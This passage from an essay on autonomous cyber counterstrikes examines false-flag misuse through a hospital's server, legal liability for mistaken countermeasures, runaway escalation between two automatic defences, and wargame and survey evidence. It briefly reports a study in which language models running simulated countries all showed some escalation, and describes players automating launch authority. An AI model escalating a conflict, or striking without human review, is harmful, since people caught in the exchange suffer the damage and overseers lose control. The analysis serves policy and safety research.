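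A third party can also use the counterstrike itself as a weapon. If the intruder in the example wants to hurt the hospital or start a quarrel between the two governments, the intruder only has to attack the power company from the hospital's server, and the agency's software will strike that server in response. Deeks cites a warning that a state could deliberately set two rivals' systems against each other this way. She adds that a neutral country that suddenly came under attack might well respond in kind.

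An honest mistake gives a state little legal protection. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts thought a reasonable mistake of fact could excuse force in self-defense, though the International Court of Justice seems to have ruled otherwise in its 2003 oil platforms case. For countermeasures, the International Law Commission and most of the experts hold that a state is responsible if it acts on a mistake. A minority would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, because states must be able to defend themselves. Schmitt sides with the majority. If the mistake were an excuse, the hospital's country would have no claim to compensation. He adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more logical it is for that state to bear the cost of its mistakes.

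### Two systems answering each other

Suppose the hospital's country also has automatic defenses. Its system detects that somebody has entered a hospital server without warning and shut it down. By the test for countermeasures, that looks like a wrongful act by a state, so the system strikes back at the cyber agency. The agency's software registers this as a second attack. A state may not take countermeasures against a lawful countermeasure, but neither system would classify the other's act as lawful.

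Margulies's leeway, harmless in a single response, could make such an exchange grow. Suppose each system may exceed the last strike by 10% and needs one second to respond. After *n* responses, the latest strike is 1.1ⁿ times as strong as the first action. After one minute it is

1.1⁶⁰ ≈ 304 times as strong

although no single response went more than 10% beyond the one before. Real exchanges would probably end sooner, because a system can't attack a computer for which it has no working exploit. Even so, the software needs a limit on the whole exchange, for instance one response per incident until a person has looked at it.

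Deeks points out that autonomy also makes it harder to signal intentions. Officials who want to limit a conflict can tell the other side that a response is over, but they can say less about an operation that nobody planned in detail.

### Do cyber operations escalate?

Cyber exchanges between states have seldom grown into open fighting so far. A 2014 study by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011, and most of the incidents were minor. The study used public records, so it presumably missed operations that stayed secret, but an exchange that grew into open fighting would have been hard to hide.

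Wargames support the same conclusion. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider analyzed six games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, in which officials and other experts played out an international crisis. In five of the six, players launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional fighting had begun. They worried that earlier use would escalate the crisis, yet they were reluctant to respond with force to large cyberattacks on their own side.

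In a larger game, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players handle a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Vulnerable teams didn't rush to use nuclear weapons, contrary to some theorists' fears. But teams with the cyber weapon tended to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, and vulnerability encouraged players to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. Players don't face real consequences, so they may be bolder or more careless than real leaders. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people will always choose to stay in control.

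In a 2019 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack than after other attacks, even when they judged the damage similar. In a later experiment, Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed invented news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks to 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only if they killed people. The power company's blackout might therefore cause little public pressure to strike back, but deaths at the hospital could cause a great deal in the neutral country.

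These studies measured the choices of people who had time to hesitate, and none tested automatic counterstrikes. Deeks takes another explanation for the restraint from Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who argue that states often lack a usable exploit when they want to retaliate. Autonomous software could weaken both restraints, since it may find an exploit faster and acts without delay unless its designers make it wait.

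The closest evidence on automation is thin. In a RAND wargame published in 2020, players commanded autonomous military systems in a crisis in East Asia, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. But this was a single game about physical forces. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, language models ran eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks, and one of the three scenarios began with a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation. The models dated from 2023 or earlier and chose their actions once per simulated day, so the study is weak evidence of how current software would behave in an exchange lasting seconds.

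Researchers could test automatic counterstrikes directly, without real targets, by connecting two automatic defenses on a closed network and feeding one of them a false alarm. They could then measure how often the other strikes back, how far the exchange grows, and whether a limit on the total number of strikes stops it. The test should also include a simulated hospital that has no part in the conflict but whose server someone else has taken over.
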